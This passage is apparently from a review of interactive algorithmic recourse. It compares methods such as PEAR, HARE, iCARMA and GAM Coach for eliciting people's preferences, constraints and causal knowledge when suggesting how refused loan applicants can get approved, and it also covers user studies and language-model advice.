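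Like PEAR, *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) uses comparisons between plans, but it starts from a set of possible cost functions instead of a probability distribution. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes an interface that guides people through choices like PEAR's.

### How much ten answers help

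De Toni and colleagues tested PEAR on two datasets common in this field. Adult contains census records, and the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. GiveMeSomeCredit contains records of borrowers. From each dataset, they took 300 people with unfavourable predictions and gave each person randomly generated weights.

The main measure was regret, the extra cost of the recommended plan compared with the plan PEAR would have found if it had known the person's true weights. Regret was scaled so that 0 means no extra cost and 1 is the regret when PEAR asks no questions. When the simulated people chose from four plans at a time and never made mistakes, ten questions reduced regret to about 0.09 on Adult and 0.15 on GiveMeSomeCredit. When they chose from two plans and sometimes made mistakes, ten questions reduced it to about 0.40 and 0.45, which is still less than half the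 regret without questions.

The next table compares PEAR, given ten answers that could include mistakes, with FARE and CSCF, two methods that ask no questions. De Toni and colleagues built PEAR on FARE, an earlier system. CSCF searches for sequences of actions by repeatedly combining and altering candidate plans. FARE and CSCF both used the population's average weights. Validity is the share of people for whom the method found a working plan, and the researchers calculated costs from each person's true weights.

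| Method | Adult: validity | Adult: average cost | GiveMeSomeCredit: validity | GiveMeSomeCredit: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 90% | 286 | 86% | 162 |
| CSCF | 78% | 154 | 57% | 101 |
| PEAR | 100% | 147 | 89% | 100 |

PEAR's plans had about 49% lower costs than FARE's on Adult and 38% lower costs on GiveMeSomeCredit. Their costs were only slightly lower than those of CSCF's plans, but CSCF left many more people without a plan. A method can achieve a low average cost by solving only the easy cases. One simple program in the same tests had an average cost of just 60 on GiveMeSomeCredit but found plans for only 12% of people.

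In a separate test on people whose scores were in the lowest quarter, PEAR found a valid plan for 99% on Adult but only 58% on GiveMeSomeCredit. FARE found one for 71% on Adult and 47% on GiveMeSomeCredit.

They also tested what happens when the graph that links the costs is wrong. They had drawn both graphs by hand, so they deleted some or all of the links at random and ran PEAR again. Validity hardly changed, since the graph affects only the costs. With every link gone, average cost rose by about 6% on GiveMeSomeCredit and 18% on Adult. (The paper's text gives 15% for Adult, but the figures in its table work out to 18%.) Deleting a quarter of the links or fewer slightly lowered the cost of plans on GiveMeSomeCredit, perhaps because there was less to learn. PEAR therefore seems to work even with a rough graph.

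These tests favored PEAR because the simulated people's costs followed the same type of formula that PEAR uses to estimate them. The tests show that ten answers are enough to estimate the numbers in such a formula fairly well, but they can't show that real people's costs follow it. Choudhury and colleagues' interviews with 41 people provide some support for that idea, since personal weights predicted about 80% of the participants' later choices. But the participants also had firm limits, which PEAR's formula leaves out.

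De Toni and colleagues agree that recourse methods need tests with real users, but point out that it is hard to create a realistic situation in which a participant feels that a machine has treated them unfairly in a decision about their own life. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) tried a compromise, in which human annotators chose plans on behalf of 100 invented people, using invented profiles and preferences. The annotators preferred the new method's plan in 57% of cases and an older method's in 25%, with no preference in the rest.

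### HARE: comparing whole outcomes

PEAR's plans are lists of actions. Kancheti, Vigneswaran and colleagues (2025), in *HARE*, instead show people complete profiles that the model would approve and let them decide how to reach one. The researchers argue that people may not know what they prefer until they see what is available. In their example, an applicant has an income of 100 and a credit score of 20, in made-up units, and says she would rather change her income. If the software follows that preference, it might tell her to reach an income of 150. But an income of 110 and a credit score of 25 would also get her approved. If she saw both options, she might decide that raising her credit score by five points is easier than raising her income by another 40 units.

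HARE (Human-in-the-loop Algorithmic Recourse) works in rounds:

1. An existing recourse method supplies a profile that the model approves.
2. The software creates variations on it that differ from each other as much as possible. It keeps the model's approval and leaves alone any features that the person can't change.
3. It moves each variation in a straight line back towards the person's current profile, stopping at the decision boundary. This removes unnecessary effort.
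4. The person compares two variations, then compares the winner with another, and so on until one is left. They can accept it, or the software can use it as the starting point for the next round.

Suppose that in step 2 the software produces a variation in which the invented applicant has $20,000 more income, $10,000 more savings and $10,000 less debt. This profile scores 11, above the pass mark of 6. In step 3, the software calculates that three-eighths of each change is enough to pass. The resulting plan is to earn $7,500 more, save $3,750 more and pay off $3,750 of debt. The applicant would compare it with other plans that also score exactly 6.

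Trimming plans in this way makes them less demanding but removes any margin for a shortfall, so someone would have to add a margin back after the applicant has chosen.

Unlike PEAR, HARE can work with almost any method for generating plans. Kancheti and colleagues tested it with six, including a search they attribute to Wachter. HARE makes no assumptions about the form of a person's costs, but it also doesn't keep a running estimate of them. If someone rejects a good option by mistake, HARE drops it. PEAR's logistic model allows for mistakes in any answer, and later answers can correct them.

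The researchers allowed 30 questions per person and simulated the answers for 150 people from each of three datasets. For each person, they picked a random profile on the decision boundary as the ideal outcome. In each comparison, the simulated person preferred the option closer to this ideal. They then measured how far HARE's final recommendation was from the ideal.

In one test on Adult, with distant ideals and Wachter's method supplying the first profile, the average distance was 0.93 without any questions. Using HARE with 30 questions reduced it to 0.69 in one round and 0.58 when the questions were spread over five rounds. Choosing among the variations at random gave 1.01, so the improvement came from the answers, not just from generating more options. The gains on GiveMeSomeCredit were smaller, from 1.07 to about 0.9 with either arrangement. A single round of ten questions gave much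 of the benefit, with distances of 0.69 on Adult and 0.95 on GiveMeSomeCredit.

One of the paper's examples shows the weakness of random ideals. A person works 35 hours a week and has no income from investments. Their simulated ideal is to work two hours a week and make about $17,000 in capital gains. HARE recommends working 20.5 hours and making about $12,500 in capital gains. Kancheti and colleagues describe this as more reasonable than the original advice, which was to work almost 42 hours and make $6,900. HARE's recommendation is closer to the ideal, but someone with no investments can't just decide to make $12,500 from them, and a real person would probably have pointed this out.

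*Human-in-the-Loop Personalized Counterfactual Recourse* (Abrate, Siciliano and colleagues, 2024) presents HIP-CORE, a system designed to balance a person's preferences against the usual goals of recourse. Kancheti and colleagues, who were presenting a rival method, say that HIP-CORE asks each person for more than 300 numerical ratings, compared with their own 30 questions. A rating is also harder to give than a choice between two options.

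In interviews by Choudhury and colleagues, participants made 25 choices in about an hour with an interviewer present. At that pace, PEAR's ten questions would take about 24 minutes, HARE's 30 would take 72 minutes, and 300 would take 12 hours. People answering on a website would go faster, though perhaps with less thought. Even so, few refused applicants would probably give 300 ratings.

### iCARMA: asking before there is a plan

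PEAR assigns a finite cost to every change, so it treats every change as possible. In the loan example, the highest cost it can assign to a unit of debt is 5. If every other plan cost 6, PEAR would recommend cutting debt even to an applicant who couldn't pay off any. More questions about preferences wouldn't solve this, because the applicant can't answer that a change is impossible.

Budde and colleagues separate hard constraints, which are the features a person can't change at all, from soft constraints, which describe how hard the person finds it to change the others. Their system, iCARMA, collects both before it computes anything. People can sort features into those they can and can't change, rank the changeable ones by difficulty, or score each one on a scale.

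These questions are quick to answer but leave out some details. Budde and colleagues mention a person who could easily raise their income, but only by up to 10%. None of the three questionnaires has a place to record that limit, so the person must either rule out raising their income or risk getting a plan that requires a larger increase.

The software turns the answers into weights using a fixed formula, which simplifies to:

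weight = lowest weight + (highest weight − lowest weight) × ((s − 1) ÷ (s_max − 1))^α

Here, s is the rank or score the person gave a feature, with 1 as the easiest, and s_max is the highest number they gave to any feature they can change. The designers choose α, which sets how quickly the weights increase. If the weights run from 1 to 7, α is 1, and the invented applicant ranks income as easiest, then savings, then debt, the weights are 1, 4 and 7.

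One neural network then chooses which features to change, and another chooses how much to change them. A third model estimates how each change would affect other features. Training takes time, but afterwards iCARMA produces plans quickly. Budde and colleagues compared it with an oracle, a program that had the true causal equations and searched a grid of possible actions. iCARMA took about ten minutes to produce plans for the test population, while the oracle took more than two hours.

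### What happens when people rule things out

Budde and colleagues generated people's constraints at random. They started with an artificial loan dataset in which everyone could in principle change their income, savings, loan amount and loan duration, then reduced the number of these features that each person could change. A plan counted as plausible if the resulting profile was at least as common in the data as the person's current one. The oracle never produced implausible plans, while iCARMA aimed for plausibility but did not guarantee it.

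| Features each person can change | Oracle: validity | iCARMA: validity | iCARMA: plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

When people could change only two features, the oracle found no plan for almost half of them. iCARMA still found a plan for nearly everyone, but more than half of the resulting profiles were implausible. Poor searching by the neural networks isn't the cause, because the oracle had a similar problem when it could also recommend implausible profiles. Its validity with two changeable features rose from 53.9% to 99.4%, but only a quarter of its plans were plausible.

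On the artificial loan data, ruling out features at random lowered iCARMA's plausibility from 88.6% to 60.0% and its validity from 99.9% to 96.3%. On the real credit records in GiveMeSomeCredit, plausibility fell less, from 95.6% to 88.6%, but validity fell more, from 88.0% to 75.3%. The plausibility test is strict, because a profile can be rarer than a person's current one and still be within reach. Even so, the declines are a warning about systems that don't ask people what they can change. If people can change only two features, a system that assumes they can change all four may report that almost everyone has recourse, when many of the plans are useless to the people who receive them.

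Rankings without hard constraints barely affected validity. Budde and colleagues describe the trade-offs as milder, but iCARMA's plausibility on the loan data still fell from 88.6% to between 53% and 63%, depending on the shape of the cost formula. In return, the share of plans that included the change the person had ranked as hardest fell from 85% to between 3% and 4% for iCARMA, and from 61% to between 39% and 49% for the oracle.

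People need a way to say that a change is impossible. If everyone's lowest-ranked change were actually impossible for them, but the questionnaire only let them rank it last, at least 39% of the oracle's plans would be impossible to carry out.

Asking people beforehand prevents some bad recommendations, but they have to answer without knowing which trade-offs are available. HARE's applicant, who initially preferred to change her income, might well have ruled out changing her credit score. Comparing plans would let her discover the better option, though she might first have to look at several plans she could never carry out. Budde and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by asking for constraints and rankings first, then asking further questions once there are plans to discuss. For the invented applicant, the system could simply ask whether any of the three changes is impossible, then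 which of the two easiest remaining plans they prefer.

### When some groups have fewer options

Budde and colleagues also examined what happens when constraints differ between groups. They kept the gender feature in the artificial loan data, where it affects income and other features. They assigned race labels at random, so race was unrelated to anything else. Each person could change only two features. People with a "privileged" profile were more likely to be able to change their income and savings, while others were more likely to be able to change the loan's amount and duration.

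Even when everyone could change all four features, women's plans required more effort and were less plausible than men's. The gap grew when the researchers assigned the two profiles at random. It grew further when they gave the privileged profile to the top quarter of earners, because women in the dataset tended to earn less.

In another test, 90% of white people and 5% of non-white people received the privileged profile. This produced a racial gap in cost and plausibility, although race had no effect on anyone's recorded features or on the lender's decision. Non-white women fared worst. A reviewer who assumed that everyone could change the same features would have missed the gap.

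The researchers chose these constraints themselves, so the results don't show how large such gaps are among real borrowers. They do give reviewers a reason to collect information about constraints, even from people who don't want a personal plan. A lender that never asks about constraints can't find out whether one group's plans are harder to follow.

### Could it pay to misreport?

All three systems depend on honest answers. Budde and colleagues assume people will answer honestly, because misreporting their preferences should get them a plan that suits them less well. This is often right, since an applicant who can't pay off debt gains nothing by claiming that it's easy.

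But the argument depends on the software turning honest answers into accurate costs, and a ranking omits how much harder one change is than another. Suppose the invented applicant finds all three changes about equally hard, with a unit of income costing 1, savings 1.1 and debt 1.2. The best plan is the debt cut, which costs 1.2, while the income rise costs 1.5. An honest ranking puts income first and debt last, so with the weights from before, the software calculates 1.5 for the income rise and 7 for the debt cut, and recommends the income rise. If the applicant falsely ranks debt as easiest and income second, the calculated costs become 1 for the debt cut and 6 for the income rise, and the applicant gets the better plan. Lying also helps the applicant if the software squares the size of each change, as iCARMA does.

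Using scores instead of ranks only partly solves this. The applicant could honestly give all three changes a 1. But the formula stretches each person's answers to cover the full range of weights, so if they gave debt a 2 because it's slightly harder, debt would get the highest weight, just as if they had given it a 4. Most applicants wouldn't know enough about the formula or the decision boundary to exploit this, but an adviser with many clients at the same lender might learn how, and so might anyone who could try an online tool repeatedly. Asking the applicant to choose directly between the two plans after the ranking would remove much of the temptation.

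Applicants can also mislead a lender without misreporting their preferences. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts, which might raise a credit score without making anyone better able to repay loans. An applicant could truthfully say that this is easy, and a system that looks for the easiest plan would recommend it. If many people followed such advice, the lender would have to retrain the model, and the plan would stop working. De Toni and colleagues warn that people might manipulate the questioning itself, whereas Kancheti and colleagues expect plans that suit people better to discourage gaming, but neither group tested its claim.

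The questions a system asks can reveal the model's decision boundary. HARE shows people profiles that lie exactly on the boundary, and three of them are enough to work out the invented lender's whole scoring rule. The same number would reveal less about a more complicated model. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) argues that an institution may withhold recourse from some people to prevent manipulation, since an applicant who knows of an approved profile could falsely claim to match it. A lender worried about this might prefer iCARMA's questionnaire, which asks about constraints and discloses nothing about the model.

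The incentives change again if someone else shares the cost of a plan. Budde and colleagues suggest that governments or other bodies could help people who have no realistic route to approval, but acknowledge that people might then exaggerate their constraints to get more help.

Honesty could also hurt applicants if the lender uses their answers to decide how much to demand. Olckers and Walsh (2023), in *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse*, discuss Path to Apple Card, a programme that gives some rejected credit card applicants steps to complete. One applicant reported having to pay off an old card and reduce their credit card debt from over $4,000 to under $670 in four months. Olckers and Walsh built a mathematical model of a lender that can accept applicants, reject them or set them a requirement. When the lender can't screen out or improve every risky applicant, it does best by accepting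 high scorers, rejecting low scorers and setting requirements for those in between. Some people in the middle group gain a chance of being accepted. Others would have been accepted without the programme and now have to do months of extra work.

In this model, the lender doesn't know exactly how much effort the requirement would take each applicant. Applicants complete it if approval is worth more to them than the effort, and the lender benefits more from a tougher requirement as long as they complete it. A lender that learned this could therefore profit by demanding as much as each applicant would tolerate. Someone who admitted that paying off debt was easy might have to pay off more of it. Applicants can safely tell an adviser who works for them what they find easy, but they have less reason to tell a lender unless it promises to use the answers only to choose between plans, and not to raise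 the standard for approval.

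## What happens when people shape their own plan?

The tests of PEAR, HARE and iCARMA used simulated applicants, so they did not account for people getting bored or not understanding a setting. Other researchers have given real people tools for adjusting a plan themselves.

A tool like this can succeed in one way and fail in another. People may be satisfied with the tool, or with the plan they choose. The plan may be good, meaning that the model would approve the person after they completed it and that they couldn't have been approved with much less effort. The person may also carry out the plan and get approved. If the invented applicant believes they could easily earn more, they might be satisfied with a plan to raise their income by $15,000, then fail to find an employer who will pay them that much more.

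### Adjusting a plan in GAM Coach

*GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) describes a web page that a bank could send to refused applicants. It opens with the applicant's data filled in and five plans, each on its own tab. A bar shows how the model would score the selected plan and marks the applicant's current score and the score they need. Each feature has a card below the bar, where the applicant can try a different value and watch the score change, set a range of values they would accept, and rate how hard the feature is to change on a six-level scale from "very easy" to "impossible". They can also limit how many features a plan may change. A button then replaces the five plans with new ones that fit these settings.

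In the researchers' example, Eve applies to borrow $15,000, but under one plan she would borrow only $9,000. She sets $12,000 as her minimum. She is about to move into a flat she has bought, so she marks a change from renting to a mortgage as very easy. She also asks for plans with at most two changes. Under one of the new plans, she would borrow about $200 less than she requested and report the mortgage.

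Eve can save this plan as a "receipt", a file that records the date, her data, the plan and a code identifying the version of the model. The bank signs the file digitally so nobody can forge it. The signed receipt is a practical form of the promise Wachter and colleagues proposed.

GAM Coach works with generalized additive models, which give points for each feature's value and add them up, with adjustments for some pairs of features. The invented lender's model is a very simple example. The software divides each feature's values into bands, so a plan becomes a list of yes-or-no choices about which band to move to. Integer linear programming is a standard way to find the best set of such choices when the goal and all the rules are sums. Leaving out the adjustments for pairs, the problem is:

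minimise the sum of dᵢᵦ × vᵢᵦ

subject to: the sum of gᵢᵦ × vᵢᵦ ≥ the points the applicant still needs

and at most one new band for each feature

Here vᵢᵦ is 1 if the plan moves feature i into band b, and 0 otherwise. The move has cost dᵢᵦ and gains gᵢᵦ points. The applicant's settings change the problem as follows.

| Setting | Effect on the problem |
|---|---|
| Difficulty | Multiplies the feature's costs by 0.1 (very easy), 0.5 (easy), 1 (neutral), 2 (hard) or 10 (very hard) |
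| "Impossible" | Removes every choice that would change the feature |
| Acceptable range | Removes the choices outside the range |
| Limit on the number of changes | Adds a rule that the v's can sum to no more than the limit |

To produce five different plans, the software solves the problem five times, each time ruling out the solutions it has already found.

Suppose the invented lender offers changes in steps of $5,000, and every unit costs 1. The first plan is to pay off $10,000 of debt. The applicant marks debt as very hard, which raises the cost of that plan from 1 to 10, so the software switches to the $15,000 income rise. The applicant doubts they could earn more than $10,000 extra, so they set that as the upper limit for income. The best plan is now to earn $10,000 more and save another $10,000. They would rather focus on one thing, so they limit plans to a single change, and the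 software recommends saving $30,000. Each setting was reasonable, but the last one led to a plan they can't follow, and they would have to work out which setting to undo.

The solver finds the plan that takes the least effort within the settings, in at most about three seconds for a model with 120 features. But it treats the features as independent. Someone who uses less of their available credit will probably change their credit score too, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

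### What 41 people did with it

Wang and colleagues recruited 50 online workers in the United States and analysed the 41 who correctly answered at least half of a short quiz about the tool. Participants watched a tutorial and then pretended to be a refused loan applicant. They could choose a record they felt comfortable with from those of 500 real applicants and edit it. This made the circumstances somewhat more personal than an assigned role, but no real loan was at stake. They used the tool until they had at least one plan they were satisfied with, then explained their choices.

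The typical participant went through three sets of plans, about 15 in all, and on average took under nine minutes to find a satisfactory one. Participants saved 63 plans in total, which averaged about two changes each. They liked plans that felt realistic and within their control, and some chose changes that would benefit them anyway, such as using less of their credit limit. About a quarter of all the changes in the saved plans were to the size of the loan, so for many participants part of the solution was to request a different amount.

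Thirty-three people chose plans that reflected their own settings, and eight chose from the first five. Wang and colleagues conclude that people prefer personalised plans, which may be true, but the study had no control group. Anyone who pressed the button twice saw ten more plans and might have found a better one even if the software had ignored their settings. The logs are stronger evidence that people differ. Participants had marked the loan amount as "very easy" to change for six of the saved plans and as "impossible" for nine, so no default could have suited both groups.

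Thirty-two people also tried out values to see how the score would change, although the task didn't require it. Most of the features they tried weren't part of the plan on the screen. They later set a preference for about half of the features they had tried, compared with 14% of those they hadn't. They may have tried features they already cared about, but the pattern also fits the argument behind HARE that people work out what they want by seeing what is available.

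Trying different values also let participants see parts of the decision boundary that applicants normally can't. Seven of them reported advice that made no sense. One participant received a plan to borrow $13 more and another plan to borrow $1,613 less. Another participant found that the model would approve a loan for a wedding but not for home improvements. If the lender collects such complaints, a reviewer could use them to find faults in the model.

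Participants rated the tool about 5 on seven-point scales for ease of use, clarity and enjoyment. Some warned that people who know less about loans would struggle. One participant read the definition of credit utilisation, the share of available credit that a person is using, and still wasn't sure what it meant.

### Guided questions or free exploration

One remedy for confusion is to offer fewer choices. Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues tested this in *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*. Their guided interface, based on PEAR's method for learning how hard changes are for each person, shows one plan at a time. The person rates the plan from "terrible" to "great", says how achievable each change in it would be, and either accepts it or asks for another. They can comment only on the features in that plan. For comparison, the researchers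 built an exploratory interface modelled on GAM Coach. It shows one or more plans and lets people set limits on any feature they could change, but it doesn't learn from their answers.

Twelve university students tried both interfaces in random order. Each student played two fictional loan applicants, one per interface, so none of them judged a plan against their own life. They then rated each interface from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including efficiency, ease and how supportive it felt. No difference between the interfaces was statistically significant.

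In their comments, several students said they found the exploratory interface more exciting because it offered more plans and more control. One student preferred the guided version because the exploratory one "took too much time and confused me". The students liked being able to test different values, but none of them used this for anything elaborate.

Time seemed to affect the two interfaces differently. Students who spent longer on the exploratory one tended to find it less efficient, and also less attractive, easy and supportive. With the guided one, those who spent longer tended to find it easier, and time had no clear effect on how efficient it seemed. Esfahani and colleagues suggest that people may feel time spent answering questions is leading somewhere. With 12 participants, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. The link between time and ease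 in the guided interface reached 0.73, but the negative correlations reported for attractiveness, ease and support in the exploratory one were between −0.12 and −0.32, which could easily be chance. (The paper also gives a correlation of 2.6 for attractiveness in the guided interface, which must be a misprint, since correlations can't exceed 1.)

The researchers propose combining the two approaches by letting people explore while gently steering them towards a solution. They didn't compare the students' final plans, so the pilot can't show whether the guided questions led to better ones.

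### Setting limits and setting priorities

*Understanding the User Perception and Experience of Interactive Algorithmic Recourse Customization* (2024) reports a larger experiment on what people should have to tell the software. Its 30 participants, mostly men in their twenties, played the role of refused loan applicants from a real lending dataset. The researchers assigned the profiles, and participants made up any other details they needed about the person's situation. The software was built on DiCE, a program that generates several different counterfactuals at once.

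Participants could set limits and priorities. To set limits, they locked a feature or gave a range within which it could change. To set priorities, they gave each feature a weight that multiplied the cost of changing it. Everyone did two tasks under each of four conditions (limits only, priorities only, both, and neither), with up to five attempts to get a useful plan.

Participants found a useful plan in 55 of 60 tasks with limits, 54 with priorities and 57 with both. They needed just over two attempts on average in each case. They also rated the plans about equally satisfying and equally easy to act on. Participants did better in all three conditions than in the one with neither, but in that condition they couldn't ask for more plans. As with GAM Coach, some of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing extra plans.

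The main difference was in participants' experience, with limits reducing frustration and priorities making the task more demanding. Twenty-three participants questioned what their weights did. One had given some features a weight of 10 and was annoyed that the software still changed them. A high weight doesn't rule out a change, just as a high cost doesn't in PEAR and "very hard" doesn't in GAM Coach. When participants could set both limits and weights, they used the weights much less.

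Repeated attempts were useful for more than correcting bad plans. Twenty-five participants stressed the importance of going back and forth with the system, and 14 would have wanted this however well it personalised its plans. One explained that even with a plan they could follow, they would still wonder whether it was the best option. Another compared the process to talking to a banker. However, the software could take 90 seconds to respond to each attempt.

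Participants felt they had done better with both kinds of setting than with one, but they didn't rate the resulting plans any higher. Budde and colleagues cite other research in which being able to express preferences made people more satisfied. Some of that satisfaction may come from having a say, so a lender can't assume that happier applicants have easier plans.

People may also follow advice more readily when they have helped shape it. *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* reports a game-based experiment that compared DiCE with UFCE, a method that builds its suggestions from users' feedback. Among the 70 participants in the final analysis, those who used UFCE performed better, were more satisfied and relied on the suggestions significantly more than those who used DiCE. Greater reliance helps people when the suggestions are right but also makes them more likely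 to act on wrong ones.

### Asking a chatbot

Language models let people describe their circumstances in their own words, including details that no card or slider covers. For example, someone who looks after a parent could tell a chatbot so, while in *GAM Coach* they would have to translate that into a limit on working hours.

Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025), in *Show Me How*, tested a chatbot that advises people on reducing their risk of heart disease. They were concerned that an ordinary counterfactual method might, for example, recommend intensive running to an 80-year-old with a heart condition. Their chatbot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a language model now several generations old, but used a separate neural network to predict the risk and DiCE to find changes that would lower it, limited to features patients can alter. It then used a language model to check whether the advice was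 practical. Users could ask why the chatbot had made a suggestion, object to it, or ask what would happen if they drank less.

The 34 participants had some knowledge of heart disease from a patient's perspective, but they worked with sample patients' records rather than their own. Using the chatbot, 28 correctly identified the main reason for a patient's risk score, 32 found ways to lower it, and 30 worked out the effect of a particular change. Each task took two or three minutes. Many praised the step-by-step advice, and one liked that they could ask any number of questions without being judged. Every participant used the chatbot, so the study can't show how much more it helped than plain counterfactuals would have. Finding a way to lower a sample patient's predicted risk is also much easier than changing one's own habits, and changing them may not lower the real risk by the same amount.

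The 14 participants with little or no experience of chatbots scored significantly lower on the tasks than the other 20, but trusted the chatbot about as much. Only 29% of them used the charts to check its advice, compared with 65% of the experienced users. The less experienced users also asked fewer follow-up questions, and often just thanked the chatbot or agreed with it. Bhattacharya and colleagues see this as a sign of possible over-reliance, though they didn't measure it directly, which would have required including some bad advice and counting how many people accepted it. They found no invented or harmful answers in the conversations.

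A chatbot can also answer people's questions without correcting their misunderstandings. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who saw three kinds of explanation, one of them counterfactual, for a model that sets credit card limits. When an explanation didn't contain what participants wanted to know, they often made a plausible guess without realising it was a guess. Giving them more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, didn't reliably correct this. The researchers then designed a chatbot that first points out what an explanation can't show and then supplies one that can. In an online study with 316 people, it made participants better at recognising unsupported conclusions. That study didn't include counterfactuals, but an applicant who assumes that exceeding a counterfactual's target can never hurt is also drawing an unsupported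 conclusion.

Chatbots are also getting better at helping people understand models. In *SimXAI* (2026), participants gave 227 correct answers with a new system and 138 with an older one, TalkToModel, and 80% preferred the new one. These results don't show whether people found a plan that suited them.

### When a true explanation is bad advice

A language model can also write advice directly from an institution's rules, without a separate program to find the changes. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, shows how this can go wrong. A family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal. A language model correctly explains that their assets are too high. The family reduces them, applies again, and gets a second refusal because of the home.

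Each independent reason for the refusal can be treated as a set of features. An explanation can lead to approval only if it names, from every set, at least one feature that the applicant can change. Naming the family's assets addresses the first reason but not the second. If all the reasons share a feature, naming that one may be enough.

Arunkumar V checked 141,750 explanations by 20 language models against exact versions of seven rule systems, including food assistance and student aid. No people took part. When a refusal had several reasons, the most capable commercial models met the condition in 92 to 99% of cases, and small open models did so in 23 to 70%. The commercial models' average fell to 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. Telling a model to name every rule behind the refusal helped all the open models that had much room to improve. Three small models did even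 better, averaging 95%, when the prompt included a computed list of all the reasons.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee good advice, because an explanation can name the right features and still recommend the wrong changes. Arunkumar V therefore had 13 of the models, two of them commercial, address the applicant, and tested the recommended changes against the rules. Depending on the model, the advice worked exactly as written in only 8 to 56% of cases.

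The institution can prevent these failures by testing every plan before an applicant sees it. Tabei (2026), in *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets*, uses a language model to propose many possible changes and keeps only those that satisfy the constraints and that the decision model approves. If a second language model does the checking, its accuracy depends on the question it is given. In Arunkumar V's tests, even a strong model could barely distinguish working explanations from failing ones when asked whether the reasons were correct, but it did so almost perfectly when asked whether acting on them would succeed.

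### From a satisfying plan to a successful one

The table compares the four main studies in which people adjusted or discussed plans.

| Study | Whose circumstances? | Satisfaction | Quality of the plan | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAM Coach | A sample applicant whom participants chose and could edit | Ratings and reasons for choosing plans | The software ensured the model's approval, but nobody measured the real effort | Not measured |
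| Guided and exploratory interfaces | Two fictional applicants | Ratings of the interfaces | Not measured | Not measured |
| Limits and priorities | Assigned applicants, with details that participants made up | Ratings of plans and workload | Participants' own opinions of whether they could follow the plan | Not measured |
| Heart-risk chatbot | Sample patients | Ratings of trust, understanding and workload | Scores on set tasks | Not measured |

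A plan's quality is easier to measure when researchers decide what counts as good. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), 131 people revised plans for a fictional family's afternoon with the help of explanations, some from a language model. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £5, depending on how well their best plan did on a fixed score. There is no such score for how hard a change would be for a refused applicant. The nearest substitute is to learn someone's preferences on one occasion and test them on another, as Choudhury and colleagues did, but this shows only that people are consistent about what they think would be hard.

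*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) distinguishes whether people follow a plan from whether following it improves their situation. The study used language models in place of human participants and, like Tominaga and colleagues, found that more demanding plans generally got lower willingness ratings. Because the applicants were simulated, the study can't show whether real applicants would keep following a plan for six months.

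Lenders could collect some of this evidence themselves. A lender that issued receipts like GAM Coach's would know which plan each applicant had chosen, and could check whether they reapplied, what had changed and whether they were approved. It would still have to contact applicants who never reapplied to find out whether they had given up, borrowed elsewhere or stopped needing the money.

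## What can experts and human causal knowledge add?

GAM Coach treats an applicant's features as independent. It can record that a raise would be easy to get, but not what would happen to the extra money. The invented applicant may know this, and that knowledge can change which plan is best.

Suppose that for this applicant, each $10,000 change in income or savings has a cost of 1, and each $10,000 change in debt has a cost of 1.4. If income has no effect on savings, the lowest-cost plan is to pay off $10,000 of debt, since a large enough raise would have a cost of 1.5. But if the applicant saves a fifth of any extra income, a raise of about $13,600 is enough, and it becomes the lowest-cost plan at 1.36.

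| What the software assumes | What it recommends | Result if the applicant saves a fifth of a raise | Result if they save none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income adds to savings | Earn about $13,600 more | Score of 6, approved | Score of 5.73, refused |
| Income has no effect on savings | Pay off $10,000 of debt | Score of 6, approved | Score of 6, approved |

In this example, a false link does more harm than a missing one. If the software wrongly assumes that a raise increases savings, an applicant who sends all their spare money to relatives would get the raise and then be refused again. If the software leaves out a real link, the applicant only does slightly more work than necessary.

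Leaving out other causal links can lead to a refusal. Suppose another applicant with the same record can't pay off debt any faster, and the only better-paid jobs are in an expensive city. Each extra $10,000 of income would cost them $5,000 of their savings. Software that ignores this would recommend a $15,000 raise, which would bring their score to only 5.25.

### Asking the applicant what causes what

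Most causal methods start with an existing causal graph. Avasarala and colleagues, for example, assume they have one and leave uncertainty about it to future work. A single graph for the whole population would also leave out differences between individuals, such as whether an applicant saves a fifth of a raise or none of it.

Tampieri and colleagues' system approximates one person's structural causal model. It asks a series of questions, uses Bayesian inference to improve the approximation after each answer, and only then recommends a plan. The answers show what else a change would affect, rather than how hard the change would be, as in PEAR.

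The loan example shows how such an update can work. Suppose the software starts with a 70% probability that the applicant would save a fifth of a raise and a 30% probability that they would save none of it. It recommends only plans with at least a 90% chance of success. The $13,600 raise has only a 70% chance of success, so the software would recommend the debt cut, which works whether or not the applicant would save part of a raise.

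It then asks whether the applicant would save part of a raise. Assume that people who would do so say yes 90% of the time, and people who wouldn't say yes 20% of the time. If the applicant says yes, the probability of the link becomes:

(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.91

The raise now passes the 90% test, and the software recommends it. If the applicant says no, the probability falls to about 23%, and the debt cut remains the best plan.

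A real system has to estimate how strong each link is as well as whether it exists. This is easiest when the relationship is linear, because one number then describes the whole link. With a non-linear link, the applicant might spend the first $10,000 of a raise on a better flat and save only the rest. The system also needs a good description of the "noise", meaning everything outside the graph that affects a feature (u in the savings equation). Tampieri and colleagues got promising results with both linear and non-linear models, but their system had trouble with complex non-linear ones. They stress that it depends on accurate approximations and careful modelling of the noise.

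All the answers were simulated, as a proof of concept. Real applicants could be wrong about themselves. Suppose an applicant expects to save 40% of a raise but would actually save 20%. The software would calculate that a $12,500 raise is enough, but the applicant would end up with a score of 5.75. Asking more questions wouldn't help if the applicant made the same optimistic guess each time.

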